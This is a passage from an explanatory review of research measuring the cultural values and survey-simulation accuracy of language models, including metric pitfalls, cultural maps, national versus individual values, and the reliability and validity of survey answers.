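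We can calculate the metric here by reducing the question to two answers, complete trust or anything less, and setting the Iraqi share at exactly 95%. For the United States, the population's distribution is (0.60, 0.40), the model's is (0.40, 0.60) and the halfway point is (0.50, 0.50). The first sum in the formula is 0.6 × log₂(1.2) + 0.4 × log₂(0.8) = 0.029. The second is the same by symmetry, so the JSD is 0.029 and accuracy is 0.97. For Iraq, the halfway point is (0.675, 0.325), the two sums are 0.333 and 0.229, and the JSD is half their total, 0.281. Accuracy is therefore 0.72, so the model seems to represent Americans far better than Iraqis.

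Now replace the model with a coin, which gives each answer 50% in every country.

| Predicted share with complete trust, both countries | Accuracy for the US (true share 60%) | Accuracy for Iraq (true share 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (the model) | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| 50% (a coin) | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 95% | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The coin beats the model in both countries, and it too scores much higher for the United States, although it contains no information about either place. An even split is close to the American answers and far from the Iraqi ones, so any model that predicts close to an even split will tend to score lower for near-unanimous populations. Mistakes about such populations can also lower the score further. A prediction on this question can score no lower than 0.60 for the United States, but as low as 0.15 for Iraq. The bias can also run the other way. A model that predicted near-unanimous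 trust everywhere would score higher for Iraq (last row of the table), again without any information about how the countries differ.

On more than half of the questions, GLM-4-9B's answers for Iraq were closer to Americans' answers than to Iraqis'. Jian and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards American values, but it may only reflect the model's uncertainty. In the example, the coin's answers are also closer to the American ones, and the model's 40% is 20 points below the American share.

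There is good evidence that many models have answered surveys somewhat as if they were choosing at random. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey. The models tended to pick whichever answer was labelled "A". When the researchers shuffled the options and averaged the results to cancel this tendency, the models' answers were closer to an even split than to the answers of the American population. GPT-4 came closest to the population, but its answers were nearer to the population's than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

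As a result, the models appeared to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern with the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that untuned models best matched Americans who were moderate or had low incomes, and poorly matched people who were over 65 or widowed. On those questions, moderates and people with low incomes had the most evenly divided answers among the political and income groups, while people who were over 65 or widowed had the least evenly divided answers among the age and marital groups.

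Jian and colleagues' results may not have arisen in the same way, since they told their models whom to imitate. They checked whether internally diverse countries are harder to simulate and found no consistent relationship, with a median correlation of 0.13 across the nine models. But their measure of diversity compares subgroups within a country, such as younger and older women. If every subgroup in one country splits 95 to 5 and every subgroup in another splits 60 to 40, both countries count as having no diversity. The check therefore doesn't show whether countries with near-unanimous answers are harder to simulate. Near-unanimity could even explain part of the link with wealth, because a hedging model will simulate people in poorer countries less accurately if they give more one-sided answers.

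Hedging does not explain every failure. Another survey question asks people to choose between freedom and security. In the survey, 70% of Americans chose freedom and 90% of Jordanians chose security. When Jian and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B in English that it was Jordanian, it gave freedom a probability of 100%. By the formula above, that prediction scores 0.24, while a 50/50 prediction would score 0.85. The error was in the direction of American opinion. The researchers chose this single question for its sharp contrast, so the result shows that such errors happen but not how often.

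One remedy is to give a model credit only for predicting answers better than an even split across the options would. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that tested 45 models on how well they simulate human behaviour, scores models this way. It measures a model's error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true shares. It then divides this by the average distance, over the whole dataset, between human answers and an even split, and subtracts the result from 1.

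This corrects the average but not the comparison between countries. In the family example, the coin is 0.10 away from the American answers and 0.45 away from the Iraqi ones, an average of 0.275, so it scores 0.64 for the United States and −0.64 for Iraq. Dividing by each country's own baseline would give the coin 0 in both, but *SimBench* uses the overall average because a population that splits exactly evenly would make that baseline zero. It would be simpler to report the coin's score for each country next to the model's.

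### What makes the scores higher or more equal

Jian and colleagues also tried several ways to improve the simulations. Writing the prompt in the population's own language produced the most striking result. When the Jordan question was in Arabic, Qwen2.5-72B gave security a probability of 79.2%, which raised its score from 0.24 to 0.98.

Across 27 countries where people mainly speak English, Chinese, Arabic or Spanish, prompts in the local language usually raised accuracy, though some models got worse. In four of eight models, the gains were fairly even across languages, and the spread in accuracy between countries shrank or stayed about the same. In the other four, the gains went mostly to particular language groups, so a different group had the highest accuracy and inequality did not shrink. Durmus and colleagues had found no such benefit from language, but their translated prompts did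 not name a country. A language may work better as a reminder of a country the prompt names than as the only clue to it.

Adding information to the prompt worked more consistently. Before each question, the researchers told the model how the same subpopulation had answered three other survey questions. For example, the prompt might state that a group of young Ethiopians was 100% likely to call religion very important. When the researchers chose the three questions with a simple keyword search, GLM-4-9B's accuracy rose from 0.739 to 0.768 and its index fell by almost half, from 0.0486 to 0.0255, meaning its scores became more even.

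How the questions were chosen mattered, though. When Qwen2.5-7B first elaborated on the question in its own words and the search used that text, its accuracy rose slightly, but its index rose from 0.0446 to 0.0716. Jian and colleagues suspect that the elaboration reintroduced the model's existing assumptions.

This method requires survey data about the people the model is supposed to simulate, so it is least available for the populations where it would help most. Some of the improvement may also come from the model learning how one-sided a group's answers tend to be. A model that hedges would then match Iraqi answers more closely even if it learned nothing about why Iraqis trust their families.

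Further training helped less. Jian and colleagues compared Llama 2 with versions that another team had trained on more text in Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish. Average accuracy rose for all six language groups. The Arabic version gained about 1.6% on average, but its results ranged from a gain of 3.4% for Morocco to a loss of 1.2% for Jordan.

Post-training on ranked answers did not systematically improve accuracy or equality. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 0.539 to between 0.511 and 0.529 in the four post-trained versions, and three of the four were more unequal than the original. Training on rankings by people usually preserved accuracy better than training on rankings by an AI model. These results are not very surprising, since the rankings were based on how helpful and harmless an answer was and contained no information about what people in different countries believe.

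### A close match can hide a caricature

Newer models can match survey results much more closely, depending on how researchers ask for answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama models on 16 World Values Survey questions, using profiles of respondents from 63 countries. When Sonnet 4.6 gave one answer per profile, the JSD between its pooled answers and the human ones was 0.274. When it gave a percentage for each option, the JSD was 0.037. Converted to accuracy, this is an increase from 0.73 to 0.96, which is larger than the difference between the best and worst models in Jian and colleagues' table.

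*SimBench* likewise found that, for models with post-training, the percentages they state when asked match people better than the probabilities of the answer letters. Jian and colleagues used the letter probabilities. They confirmed that these agree closely with the results of sampling 100 answers, but sampling draws on the same probabilities, so the check does not show how well their models would have done if asked for percentages.

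Even a very low JSD can be misleading. Chen and colleagues pooled the answers from all countries, so errors about different countries could cancel out. They therefore also measured how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains. In Sonnet 4.6's single answers, group explained more of the variation than it does among real people in 31 of 32 combinations of question and grouping. The most extreme result came from an American survey, in which political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers.

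The models also predicted individuals' answers poorly. The best of the four was right 27.7% of the time, compared with 38.8% for guessing the most common answer among people with the same country and demographic traits.

These exaggerated differences seem to contradict the Iraqi example, in which a model gave two very different countries the same answer. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues used other models and another method. But a model can also make both mistakes at once. If it gives nearly the same answer for everyone in a country, the country will account for most of the variation, even when the model misjudges how much that country differs from others. Neither mistake will necessarily show up in a pooled score.

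### Who agrees with the models within Europe

Country averages also don't show whether a model's answers are closer to those of some of a country's people than to those of others. To examine this, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used European Social Survey answers from 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They asked ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral the same questions about values and opinions, 20 times each and only in English. The prompts did not tell the models whom to imitate, so the study measures whom they resemble by default.

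Its score compares each respondent with the model's most frequent answer. For one question, it is

score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of points on the scale

and each person's score is the average over all questions. Two steps of disagreement on a five-point scale give 0.6. Unlike the JSD, this score takes the order of the options into account. On the other hand, it reduces the model to one answer per question, so it cannot reward a model for reflecting disagreement within a population.

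The models' average scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, but all ten showed broadly similar differences between groups. Their answers were closer to those of people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs. The largest economic gap, 0.0385, was between people who felt most and least able to live comfortably on their household's income. That equals about a fifth of a step on every five-point question, which is small for any one answer, but the other measures of social class showed gaps in the same direction.

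Agreement with the models varied more by religion. Less religious respondents agreed more with the models, and Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims, whose average was the lowest of any social group in the study. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gay rights and gender equality may explain much of this difference, because most models either supported equal rights or refused to answer. The analysis leaves out eight questions that at least one model never answered. Several were on controversial subjects, where the gaps could be larger or smaller than the published ones.

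As a control similar to the coin flip, the researchers also calculated how each group would score against an imaginary model that always chose the middle of the scale. Groups differed in how readily they chose extreme answers, but not in a way that could explain the main results. These differences may still have affected some groups' scores, especially with models that favoured the middle, such as Mistral Large.

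The gap between countries was wider than the gap between groups within any of the 15 social characteristics. Swedes, who agreed most with the models, scored 0.0896 higher than Bulgarians, who agreed least. The differences between countries barely shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social mix. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294. This suggests that Sweden's higher score is not mainly due to having more of the educated and secular people with whom the models agree.

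For most models, a respondent's country alone explained between 15% and 22% of the variation in individual scores. The lowest figure was 7.3%, for Mistral Large, and the highest was 27.8%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The 15 social characteristics together explained about as much as country did, or less. Country and social characteristics combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained.

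How much a country explains also depends on the survey questions. Wightman and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 21 questions about abstract personal values, such as how important it is to be loyal to friends or to follow traditions. For the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, country explained much less than before, in absolute terms and relative to the social characteristics. The full set also includes topical questions, such as those on European unification and adoption by same-sex couples, where national politics and media may have more influence.

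## Placing models on maps of cultural values

A similarity score shows how far a model's answers are from a country's, but not in which direction. Cross-cultural researchers had already looked for a few dimensions that capture most of the differences between countries, because nobody can take in a table of average answers to hundreds of questions from a hundred countries. Studies of language models have borrowed three of the resulting frameworks.

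### Hofstede, Schwartz and Inglehart-Welzel

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede analysed more than 100,000 questionnaires that IBM collected from its employees around the world between about 1967 and 1973. He averaged the answers within each country and looked for questions whose averages rose and fell together across countries. This gave four dimensions: power distance (how far people accept inequalities of power), individualism, uncertainty avoidance and masculinity. Long-term orientation and indulgence came later, from other surveys.

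A Hofstede score places a country relative to other countries on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. The United States scored 91 for individualism, the highest in the original data. This does not mean that 91% of Americans are individualists. The original data came from employees of a single company, IBM, which made the respondents' jobs more comparable, but these employees were hardly typical of their countries.

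In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), the psychologist Schwartz studied the values of individuals. People, mostly teachers and students, rated how important values such as social justice or obedience were as guiding principles in their lives. Schwartz grouped the values into ten types by the goals they serve, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and arranged the types in a circle, with compatible types next to each other and conflicting types on opposite sides. Schwartz tested this theory on 97 samples from 44 countries by checking whether values that people rated similarly fell close together. A person's score for security is their average rating of the security values, usually compared with their ratings of all values. A high score means that security matters more to them than most other values do. Schwartz later developed a separate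 theory for comparing whole societies, as described in *Studying Values* (2011).

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used representative national samples from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart to make a cultural map with two axes. The map needs answers to only ten questions.

| Axis | Topics of the questions |
|---|---|
| Survival to self-expression | Happiness; trust in people; signing petitions; whether homosexuality is justifiable; whether order and stable prices matter more than free speech and a say in government |
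| Traditional to secular-rational | Importance of God; whether abortion is justifiable; national pride; respect for authority; whether children should learn faith and obedience or independence and determination |

A country's coordinates are the averages of its people's scores on the two axes. In a country far to the right, many people trust others, sign petitions and accept homosexuality.

Researchers cannot convert scores from one framework into scores from another, because each dimension combines answers from a particular set of people to a particular set of questions, and the questionnaires overlap little. A country's score on Hofstede's individualism does give a decent estimate of its self-expression score, because the two tend to correlate across human societies, but a model's answers need not follow the same pattern. Shared terms can also mislead. In Schwartz's theory of societies,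 "harmony" means fitting into the world instead of trying to master it. Western Europe scores high on it and China scores low, though someone who took the word to mean smooth relations between people might expect the reverse.

### How GPT got its coordinates

The best-known placement of models on the cultural map is by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. The final version, published in 2024, covers five OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Its method is still the template for later work:

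1. The researchers collected answers to the ten questions from 393,536 interviews in 112 countries and territories between 2005 and 2022. They dropped five countries where at least one question had no valid answers.
2. They put all the questions on a common scale by subtracting each question's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the ten answers that varies most between people, followed by a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. A rotation made the two sums easier to interpret.
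3. They rescaled each person's two scores to match the published map, with x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01, and averaged them by country.
4. They told each model that it was "an average human being", asked it the ten questions and calculated its coordinates with the same means, standard deviations and weights. For every model except GPT-3, they averaged the results over ten wordings, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen".
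5. They measured the straight-line distance from the model to each country, d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²).

GPT-4o was very close to Finland (d = 0.20) and Andorra (0.21), and furthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). All five models were on the self-expression side of the map. They differed more on the other axis, with no trend over time. Tao and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why all five lean toward self-expression: the English prompts, the training text and the values of developers in the United States. The study cannot distinguish between them.

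A short distance on the map is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks. The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so a model can be placed next to Finland and still answer several of them differently from most Finns. The map also compares a single respondent, the model, with a country's average. If 60% of a population say that most people can be trusted, the country's average falls between the two possible answers. A model that must choose one answer gets the same score on that question as a country where everyone gives that answer.

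Tao and colleagues then told the models that they were born and living in a particular country. This cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 for GPT-4o and from 2.69 to 1.65 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5-turbo improved less, from 3.35 to 2.83. The distance between GPT-4o and Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

But naming the country did not help for 29% of countries with GPT-4o, and Finland is the most striking case. The model's answers were 0.20 from Finland's position on the map when it answered as an average human being, and 2.43 away when it answered as a Finn. Its default position was a single point that happened to be near Finland, so this closeness is not evidence that the model could represent Finnish values accurately.

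### Distance from the United States

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) did not use fixed axes, and asked which people researchers had in mind when they called a model's answers "human-like". Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for populations that are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. These populations are unusual by world standards. For example, they tend to be more individualistic, more trusting of strangers and less deferential to authority.

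The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, sampling 1,000 answers to each, and kept 262 variables for analysis. For each of 65 nations, they correlated GPT's average answers with the population's to score how closely GPT resembled that population. For the 49 nations with available data, they then correlated these scores with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States and found r = −0.70. The more a population differed from Americans, the less GPT tended to resemble it.

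That number adds less information than it seems to, because the measure of cultural distance also comes from World Values Survey answers. If GPT's answers resemble those of Americans, populations that answer the survey differently from Americans will tend to differ from GPT too. Resemblance to GPT also correlated more strongly with human development and with GDP per person (0.85 for each) than with cultural distance, so wealth may describe the pattern at least as well as culture does.

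Better support comes from a word-pairing test rather than a values survey. The researchers gave GPT sets of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and asked which two belonged together. WEIRD people more often pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's pairings were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

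A model's answers may be far from those of even the closest population. In part of Atari and colleagues' analysis, GPT's answers fell outside the range of all the human populations. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues confirmed a bias towards WEIRD values but found that models also represented some other populations relatively well, including those of East Asia and Russia.

### Newer models on the map

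Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated Tao and colleagues' exercise with twelve models in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They could place ten of the models, all on the self-expression side, though the exact coordinates are doubtful given their noise estimates.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, placed more recent models and avoided the one-answer problem by asking each model to estimate what percentage of a population would choose each option, then averaging ten estimates per question. They also weighted the components of each axis equally instead of using principal component analysis, so their distances cannot be compared with those of Tao and colleagues. On their scale, the average country is 0.40 from the centre of the map.

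| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Share of real change reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 68% |

With no country named, all four models did worse than a guess at the centre of the map. Naming the country cut the distance by 61% to 71%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o in the older study. Newer models probably know more about different countries, but asking for percentages may account for part of the gain. Memorization may also help. Wightman and colleagues point out that models have probably seen the World Values Survey's questions and results in training, because the survey is old and widely published.

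Of the four models, all but Gemini still placed countries too far towards self-expression. Claude also placed them too close together on the traditional-secular axis, where their spread was 65% of the real one.

Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries that the models placed least accurately. GPT-4o had also done poorly on Taiwan, with its distance growing from 2.40 to 3.94 when the prompt named Taiwan. These results are compatible with Qi and colleagues' result for East Asia if theirs concerns the models' own answers, because a model can resemble a population by default and still imitate it badly, as happened with Finland.

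Daryani and colleagues mainly examined whether models track how countries change over time. They compared each country's path across at least three surveys since about 1999 with the path a model gave when told the year. The last column of the table shows the median share of the movement that each model reproduced for the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction. Six other countries, including India and Japan, reversed course. The four models reproduced the reversal in 4 of the 24 model-country pairs.

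The paper also reports that the models' picture of a country lags 4.5 to 7 years behind its latest survey. The evidence for this lag is weaker than the evidence that models understate change. The researchers matched each answer given without a year to the nearest survey, so an error could place a model behind the latest survey but not ahead of it. A model that matched surveys at random would be a little over one survey behind on average, and the four models were 0.7 to 1.0 surveys behind.

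### Western and Chinese models

If models pick up values from their training text and their annotators, models from different countries might express different values. Kan and colleagues report that, in a three-stage audit, Western models consistently prioritized individualistic ideas such as "Autonomy", while Chinese models favoured relational ones such as "Harmony". The paper attributes this difference to "cultural imprinting", first in pre-training and then through human feedback. It warns that a single standard could make cultural differences look like moral failings, and recommends locally aligned models and new fairness metrics.

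This four-page workshop paper reports a contrast and proposes an explanation, but it is too short to establish either firmly. The explanation is weaker than the contrast because comparing finished Western and Chinese models cannot show which stage of training made them differ. That would require testing the same models before and after each stage, as Bladon and Bent did for post-training and geopolitical bias. The paper's "Harmony" label refers to relationships and differs from the harmony on which China scores low in Schwartz's theory.

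Other evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Cultural and Linguistic Alignment Across the LLMs* gave GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen culturally sensitive scenarios and found much the same contrast, with the Western models more individualistic and direct. But GPT-4 changed its style when the prompt was in Chinese, so the language of the conversation may explain some of the difference. *Faithful or evasive?* cites a cross-cultural evaluation in which models grouped more by how their developers had aligned them than by the developers' nationality.

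The cultural map gives little support to a clean split between Chinese and Western models. Nguyen and Ahmad could place ten models, and the four Chinese ones all fell on the self-expression side with the Western models. In Daryani and colleagues' study, China's Qwen exaggerated countries' self-expression more than any of the three American models did. A Chinese model may well talk more about harmony when it gives advice and still lean toward self-expression on a values survey. For now, the autonomy-harmony contrast is a plausible hypothesis about some models in some situations.

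### Do nations have values?

Local alignment assumes that a place has values to align with, and all the maps in this section use nations as the places. Cross-cultural psychologists disagree about whether the nation is the right unit for comparing values.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three sets of surveys, the largest with 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and much more variation within countries than between them. People nearly everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, relatedness and competence as highly important. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for values shared within a culture but not across cultures. Fischer and Schwartz conclude that the data refute strong claims that culture determines values.

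In *On "Nationology"* (2021), Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues reply that culture is collective by definition, so variation between individuals is the wrong thing to look at. They compare a nation to a gravitational field that keeps its members in orbit around a central tendency. When they averaged World Values Survey answers by town or region, nations accounted for most of the remaining variation. Ethnic, linguistic and religious groups added almost nothing to what the nation already explained.

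Both findings can be true of the same data. Suppose two countries average 4 and 6 on a ten-point question, and individuals in each have a standard deviation of 2. The variance between the countries is 1 and the variance within them is 4, so country explains 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, of the variation between people. Averaging the same answers within towns of 100 randomly mixed residents shrinks the variance within countries to 4 ÷ 100 = 0.04, so country explains 1 ÷ 1.04, or 96%, of the variation between towns.

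Some of what Akaliyski and colleagues call the "miracle of aggregation" is therefore arithmetic. It is not all arithmetic, because real towns are not random mixtures, and if a country's regions had very different values, averaging would not have hidden it. Their result is a good reason to compare a model with national averages when the question is about nations. It is a poor reason to expect a national average to describe a particular person. (Whether the members of a group agree enough to share a culture at all is a further question, which anthropologists have their own method for answering.)

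A relationship between country averages can even reverse among individuals. In an invented example, three countries have three people each, and each person rates, from 1 to 10, how important personal freedom is and how much they trust strangers.

| Country | Each person's ratings (freedom, trust) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Y | (4, 6), (5, 5), (6, 4) | (5, 5) |
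| Z | (7, 9), (8, 8), (9, 7) | (8, 8) |

Countries that value freedom more are more trusting, but within every country, the people who value freedom most trust strangers least. Assuming that a pattern across countries also holds for individuals is called the ecological fallacy. In *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers still don't appreciate how much comparing societies differs from comparing individuals' minds, and that this misunderstanding slows the field's progress.

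Hofstede's dimensions are especially easy to misapply to individuals because they come from correlations between country averages. A developer might look up Nigeria's scores and instruct a chatbot to treat Adunni, a Nigerian user, as a collectivist who respects hierarchy. Even if the scores are accurate for Nigeria, the chatbot could misjudge what she wants to say to her brother about a guest list.

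## Whether human surveys can measure culture in a model

A national average may describe Adunni badly, but people like her did at least answer the survey behind it. Researchers who give the same questions to a language model, and conclude that it has secular or individualistic values, rely on four assumptions:

1. The model's answers are stable, so trivial changes in wording don't change the result.
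2. Its answers to related questions reflect one underlying trait, not a habit such as choosing high numbers.
3. This trait is the same one that the survey measures in people.
4. The trait predicts what the model does outside the survey, for example when it gives advice.

Stability is a matter of reliability. The other assumptions concern construct validity, which is whether an instrument measures the thing it claims to measure.

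Some survey metrics don't require all four assumptions. If a model predicts how Jordanians answered a question, anyone can check the prediction against the Jordanian results, regardless of the model's own traits. All four matter when a study claims to have found the values a model holds by default.

### Whether the answers are stable

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in 15 countries had answered. They varied only the format, listing the options in ascending or descending order and asking for either an option's number or its text. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries on the same questions, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

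Indirect questions did not solve the problem. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models which version they preferred. Telling the models to explain their reasoning before answering significantly changed the ratings on three of Hofstede's six dimensions.

Their test of whether models can imitate a country is less convincing because, as on the cultural map, it compares a model's single answers with national averages, which makes the model look extreme. If two countries average 0.55 and 0.65, a model that answers 1 is 0.45 and 0.35 away from them, and so is any citizen who fully agrees. With a prompt taken from earlier work, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as two countries' answers were from each other. An optimized prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. Daryani and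 colleagues, who asked newer models for percentages, had much more success with naming a country in the prompt.

Nguyen and Ahmad measured instability separately for each question. They gave 12 models the ten questions behind the cultural map and calculated three standard deviations. One, σ(seed), describes how much a model's answer varied when they repeated the same prompt ten times. Another, σ(prompt), describes how much it varied over 30 versions of the instructions, which combined three tones with ten descriptions such as "a typical person". The last, σ(culture), describes how much the models' average answers differed from one another. The noise-to-signal ratio is

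NSR = (σ(seed) + σ(prompt)) ÷ σ(culture)

When models rated how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10, the answers of Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, had a standard deviation of 1.48 over repetitions and 1.37 over instructions. The models' averages had a standard deviation of 1.46, so the combined noise was almost twice the spread of the models' averages ((1.48 + 1.37) ÷ 1.46 = 1.95).

Nguyen and Ahmad could calculate the ratio for 117 model-question pairs, and it was above 1 for 49 of them. Larger models were not always steadier. The ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o, but on only two for GPT-4o-mini.

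The count of 49 is probably too pessimistic. Independent sources of noise partly cancel out, so statisticians usually add their squares and take the square root. That would lower Yi-6B's ratio to 1.38 and GPT-4o-mini's ratio on national pride from 1.18 to 0.86. The ratio also describes single answers, and researchers can reduce the noise by averaging many. Despite its name, σ(culture) compares models with each other, not with countries. If all the models agreed on a question, the ratio would be enormous even if each model's answers hardly varied.

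The effect of tone is harder to dismiss because it remained after Nguyen and Ahmad averaged over the ten descriptions. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map. That is about as far as GPT-4o was from the average country in Tao and colleagues' study.

Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, moved by no more than 0.11 units and gave the same answer every time on seven of the ten questions. Yet its score on the secular axis was far above those of the countries and too high to fit on the researchers' chart. This illustrates that a model's answers can be very reliable without being meaningful.

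The general lean towards self-expression is more robust. With neutral instructions, the ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place had self-expression scores from 0.88 to 6.05, and seven of them would stay in the self-expressive half of the map even if they moved 2.4 units towards survival values. A shift of that size could easily change which country a model is closest to.

### Refusals and neutral answers

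Nguyen and Ahmad could not place the other two models on the map because both models refused to answer some of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer about homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 instructions. AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic, gave none about national pride. These questions are among those that best distinguish countries, so leaving them out removes much of what the map is supposed to measure. Counting a refusal as an answer that never varies would be worse, because the refusals would then rank as the most reliable results in the study.

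Rewording a survey question to avoid refusals can make the results noisier. AceGPT sometimes refused to answer when asked how important God was, so the researchers at first asked about "the role of God" instead. That version had a median noise-to-signal ratio of 1.45, the highest of the ten questions. Returning to the survey's original wording lowered the ratio to 0.95.

The available answers can also create an apparent preference. In an earlier study, Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues found a similar hierarchy among 11 countries using a four-point scale with no middle option, but when they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. This does not prove that GPT-4o is impartial, since a model trained to avoid controversy might choose the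 neutral option and still favour some countries elsewhere. Neither result alone is enough to support a claim about whose lives it values.

### A trait or a habit of answering

A model's answers could be stable only because it tends to choose one end of the scale. Psychologists detect this tendency, which they call response bias, by including statements that describe opposite traits. Someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should tend to disagree with "I keep my cool".

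Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also completed. They describe each answer as

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

where m is the middle of the scale, θ is the trait, b is the response bias, and k is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a reversed one. Averaging the two kinds of statement separately makes it possible to estimate both θ and b. Suppose a respondent on a five-point scale averages 5 on statements about worrying and 2 on statements about keeping calm. The trait is 3 + (5 − 2) ÷ 2 = 4.5, a strong tendency to worry, and the bias is (5 + 2) ÷ 2 − 3 = 0.5. A respondent who averages 4 on both has a trait of 3, exactly in the middle, and a bias of 1.

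Across the five traits in the questionnaire, the correlation between the two averages ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models. Models that agreed more strongly that they worry also tended to agree more strongly that they keep their cool. The share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + r) ÷ 2, where r is the correlation. This share is 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models.

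Five of the models gave the same number for every statement, but leaving them out did not change the pattern. Commercial models were less biased than open ones, though still more biased than the average person.

These percentages describe differences between models, so if post-training had made every model equally calm, even a small bias would account for most of the remaining differences. This is unlikely to fully explain the percentages, because the models' trait scores were mostly near the middle of the scale, with no strong shared tendency.

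Meyer and colleagues studied personality and risk-taking, so their percentages may not apply to cultural values. But the cultural map could have the same problem. On its question about homosexuality, 10 means "always justifiable", and every usable answer Nguyen and Ahmad got from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B was a 10. These answers may reflect tolerance or a bias towards the highest number. Repeating the question with 10 meaning "never justifiable" would help to distinguish the two.

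### Whether the survey measures the same thing in every country

Even among people, a survey may measure different things in different countries. Measurement invariance is the property that people with the same underlying trait answer alike whatever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give Meredith's formal definition from 1993:

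F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the answer, ξ (xi) is the trait, g is the group and F is the distribution of answers. Once we know how strong a person's trait is, also knowing their country should not help us predict their answer.

Researchers usually test this by fitting an equation to each question in each country:

answer = α + λξ + error

The loading λ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and α is the answer's starting level. Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together in every country. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance, which researchers need to compare national averages, requires equal starting levels as well. Suppose that "most people" makes respondents in one country think of their neighbours and those in another think of strangers. If α is 1 in the first country and 0 in the second, while λ is 1 in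 both, then people with a trust level of 5 will average 6 in the first country and 5 in the second. The countries would seem to differ in trust even though they differ only in how people understand the question.

The World Values Survey does poorly on such tests. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Alemán and Woods, which found that the survey's value orientations have neither configural nor metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) describes trying a similar test on the self-expression index, but the countries differed so much that the statistical model never reached a solution. The short Schwartz questionnaire in the European Social Survey does better, and studies have found metric invariance across countries.

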